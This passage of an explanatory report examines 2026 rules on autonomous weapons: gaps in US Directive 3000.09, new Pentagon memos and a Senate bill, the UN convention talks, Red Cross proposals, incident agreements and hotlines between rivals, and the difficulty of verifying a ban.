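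These requirements are serious, and they are more specific than the phrase that gets the most attention, that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, describes the 2023 text in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update.

But the directive gives no figures for how safe or reliable a weapon has to be. It directs developers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and it makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It also doesn't limit how many identical weapons may operate at once, call for varied software, or set a maximum time for a stop command to take effect. It covers enemy countermeasures but has no specific rule for two automated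 forces that react to each other.

The 2023 version added an exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels against objects, not people. A group of armed drones guarding a robotic ship would still need testing but could skip the review, even though it might end up in a standoff like the one Altmann and Sauer describe. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

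The directive excludes cyber weapons and software that is not part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the military should treat the chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon in its own right. That would bring more scrutiny to errors like the outdated target record in Minab.

The directive only determines which weapons need extra review, according to Lawfare, a publication about national security law. Supporters and critics sometimes expect it to do things it was never meant to do. Horowitz told Schneider that other policies and the law of war govern the use of force. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well it works, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's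 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

American allies use similarly broad language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how many weapons one person may supervise.

### How have the rules changed in 2026?

American policy has moved towards faster adoption. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). That standard does not address accidents, because a lawfully planned attack can still carry a high risk of going wrong. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous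 weapons, and the Pentagon then took coercive measures against it.

The targeting doctrine approved in April goes further than the Pentagon's public assurance that its AI only supports human decisions. According to NDTV, the doctrine says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

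Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the rules, although internal practice may already have changed. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology or gradually weaken them.

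On 28 September Hegseth also signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the memo bars one service from repeating another's weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo also requires officials to grant interim approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and commanders to weigh the danger of delay against the danger of using the system.

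There is a good case for speed, since a better defence might have saved the six soldiers at Port Shuaiba. But a second safety review sometimes finds problems the first one missed. Many counter-drone weapons also fire into airspace shared with friendly aircraft, where crews have made some of their worst mistakes. The memo does not change the existing rules on when troops may use these systems.

The US military is preparing to use far more autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants a new command, covering drones and other uncrewed forces, to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The army has separately ordered faster fielding of systems including "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through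 Project Agincourt*.

Congress may add safeguards. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. It would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. Liang reports that the bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful part, because engineers could use it to spot a flaw that had appeared only once in each of several units.

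The bill gives much of the testing work to an independent Pentagon office whose proposed budget the administration has cut by two-thirds. The bill would also create a robotics command with its own authority to run operational tests. This could speed up testing, but the command would be judging weapons it also wanted to field. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not passed a final bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

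### What did the UN talks produce?

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles, under which people remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons and risk assessment should be part of design and testing. A review conference in 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the United States said it preferred a non-binding text, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

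The next review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. But states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

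Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, diplomats said in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

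Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law found it disappointing but said it could have been much worse, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The result is progress because the experts now have to develop an instrument instead of only discussing the subject, but it places no new limit on any weapon before 2028 at the earliest.

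The UN General Assembly has been more supportive because it votes by majority. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and a year later it arranged further consultations in New York. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its disarmament committee that called for negotiating an instrument. Resolutions of this kind do not bind governments or set safety standards for weapons.

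The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its 2021 position matches many of the technical safeguards. The Committee calls for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and wants people to be able to step in and switch a weapon off in time. The limit on scale is especially relevant to cascades, because it could restrict how many identical weapons a commander sends out together.

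The position is still mainly about protecting people under the law of war. A ban on weapons that target people would not stop a drone from mistakenly sinking a coastguard boat, because its target would be the boat. Establishing who is responsible for a machine's attacks also does little to stop a faulty swarm. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that the international debate had concentrated on responsibility, and that this does not cover every way an accident can happen.

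Negotiators could write more precise rules on failure, as the same convention already does for some landmines. Under a 1996 protocol, no more than 10% of anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates them, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. Checking a mine's timer is much easier than checking software that recognises targets, but a treaty could set similar limits on how long an autonomous weapon stays active.

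### What could rivals agree on?

Rivals can reduce the danger of accidents without giving up any weapons. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and mock attacks. Captains had to keep clear of each other's ships, signal their intentions, and avoid aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

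Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement worked partly because it did not need inspectors, since each navy could see for itself when the other broke a rule.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their other suggestions included marking autonomous craft or having them signal how they are operating, agreeing on areas they should not enter, sharing methods for safety testing, and keeping people in control of nuclear launch decisions. These are known as confidence-building measures because they help rivals understand each other's behaviour without requiring trust.

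The proposed forbidden zone around missile submarines would prevent some encounters. After a mistaken attack by an autonomous craft, a signal identifying the craft as autonomous might make its owner's explanation more believable. But the signal could also help an enemy identify which craft to deceive, and a navy might send it falsely.

Rules for captains also need changing before software can follow them, because a captain can interpret an instruction to stay "well clear" but a program needs a specific distance. A distance that suits a destroyer may be too short for a fast drone boat, which crosses 500 metres in 25 seconds at 20 metres a second. Setting the distance in software does, however, remove the risk that a captain will ignore it out of anger or to show off.

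Hotlines can help after an accident if the other side answers. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban Missile Crisis more dangerous. The United States and China also have a defence telephone link, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call between the two defence ministers. A useful agreement on autonomous weapons would therefore need to settle who calls, how quickly the other side answers, and what information the owner of a faulty weapon must provide.

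The clearest agreement between the United States and China on military AI covers only nuclear decisions. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement included no means of verification and did not cover software that warns of an attack, or conventional drones that might threaten nuclear forces by mistake. The Senate committee's bill would turn part of the commitment into American law by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

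American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026. In July, *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) mentioned no agreement from that meeting and still described the two countries as facing "shared risks without shared rules". There is no public sign of an agreement on incidents between autonomous weapons, although a private understanding would be hard to detect.

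### Would a ban work?

Campaigners want binding law because a government can drop voluntary rules when it changes its mind. Hehir, of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, writes that 130 governments support a binding instrument. This is a different measure from the roughly 100 that pressed for rapid action in Geneva, or the 163 that backed the UN resolution. Few of the supporters want to ban every autonomous weapon. The Red Cross proposal, for example, would allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, with limits on its use.

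Opponents of a ban worry that they would obey it while their rivals cheated. They also argue that autonomous weapons can be more accurate than older ones, and that jamming leaves some armies little choice but to use them. These are strong objections to a complete ban but weaker ones to limits on area, duration or swarm size, which would leave much of the military benefit intact.

Willing states could write a treaty outside the consensus system. Countries did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and more than 160 joined, although the United States, Russia and China did not. The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers would do little about those powers' swarms, which are the ones most likely to meet in a crisis.

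Verification may be the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software change can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous within hours. Inspecting the hardware helps only sometimes. A drone with no antenna cannot receive radio commands, but a pilot might still control it through a fibre-optic cable. Kritski and Almeida cite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as an example of fear leading to cooperation, but that treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

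Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. For each attack, a military would keep a sealed record of the sensor data and the operator's decision. It would then give inspectors a short code calculated from the record. The code would reveal nothing about the attack, but changing even one detail of the record would produce a different code. In a dispute, the military could hand over the full record, and inspectors could check that nobody had altered it since the attack.

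The weapon's record might also help a government convince a neighbour that an attack was an accident. It would not show whether the operator had thought about the target or approved it in half a second, and a military intent on cheating could enter false data from the start. The record would also be lost if the weapon could not transmit it before destroying itself on impact, as one-way drones do.
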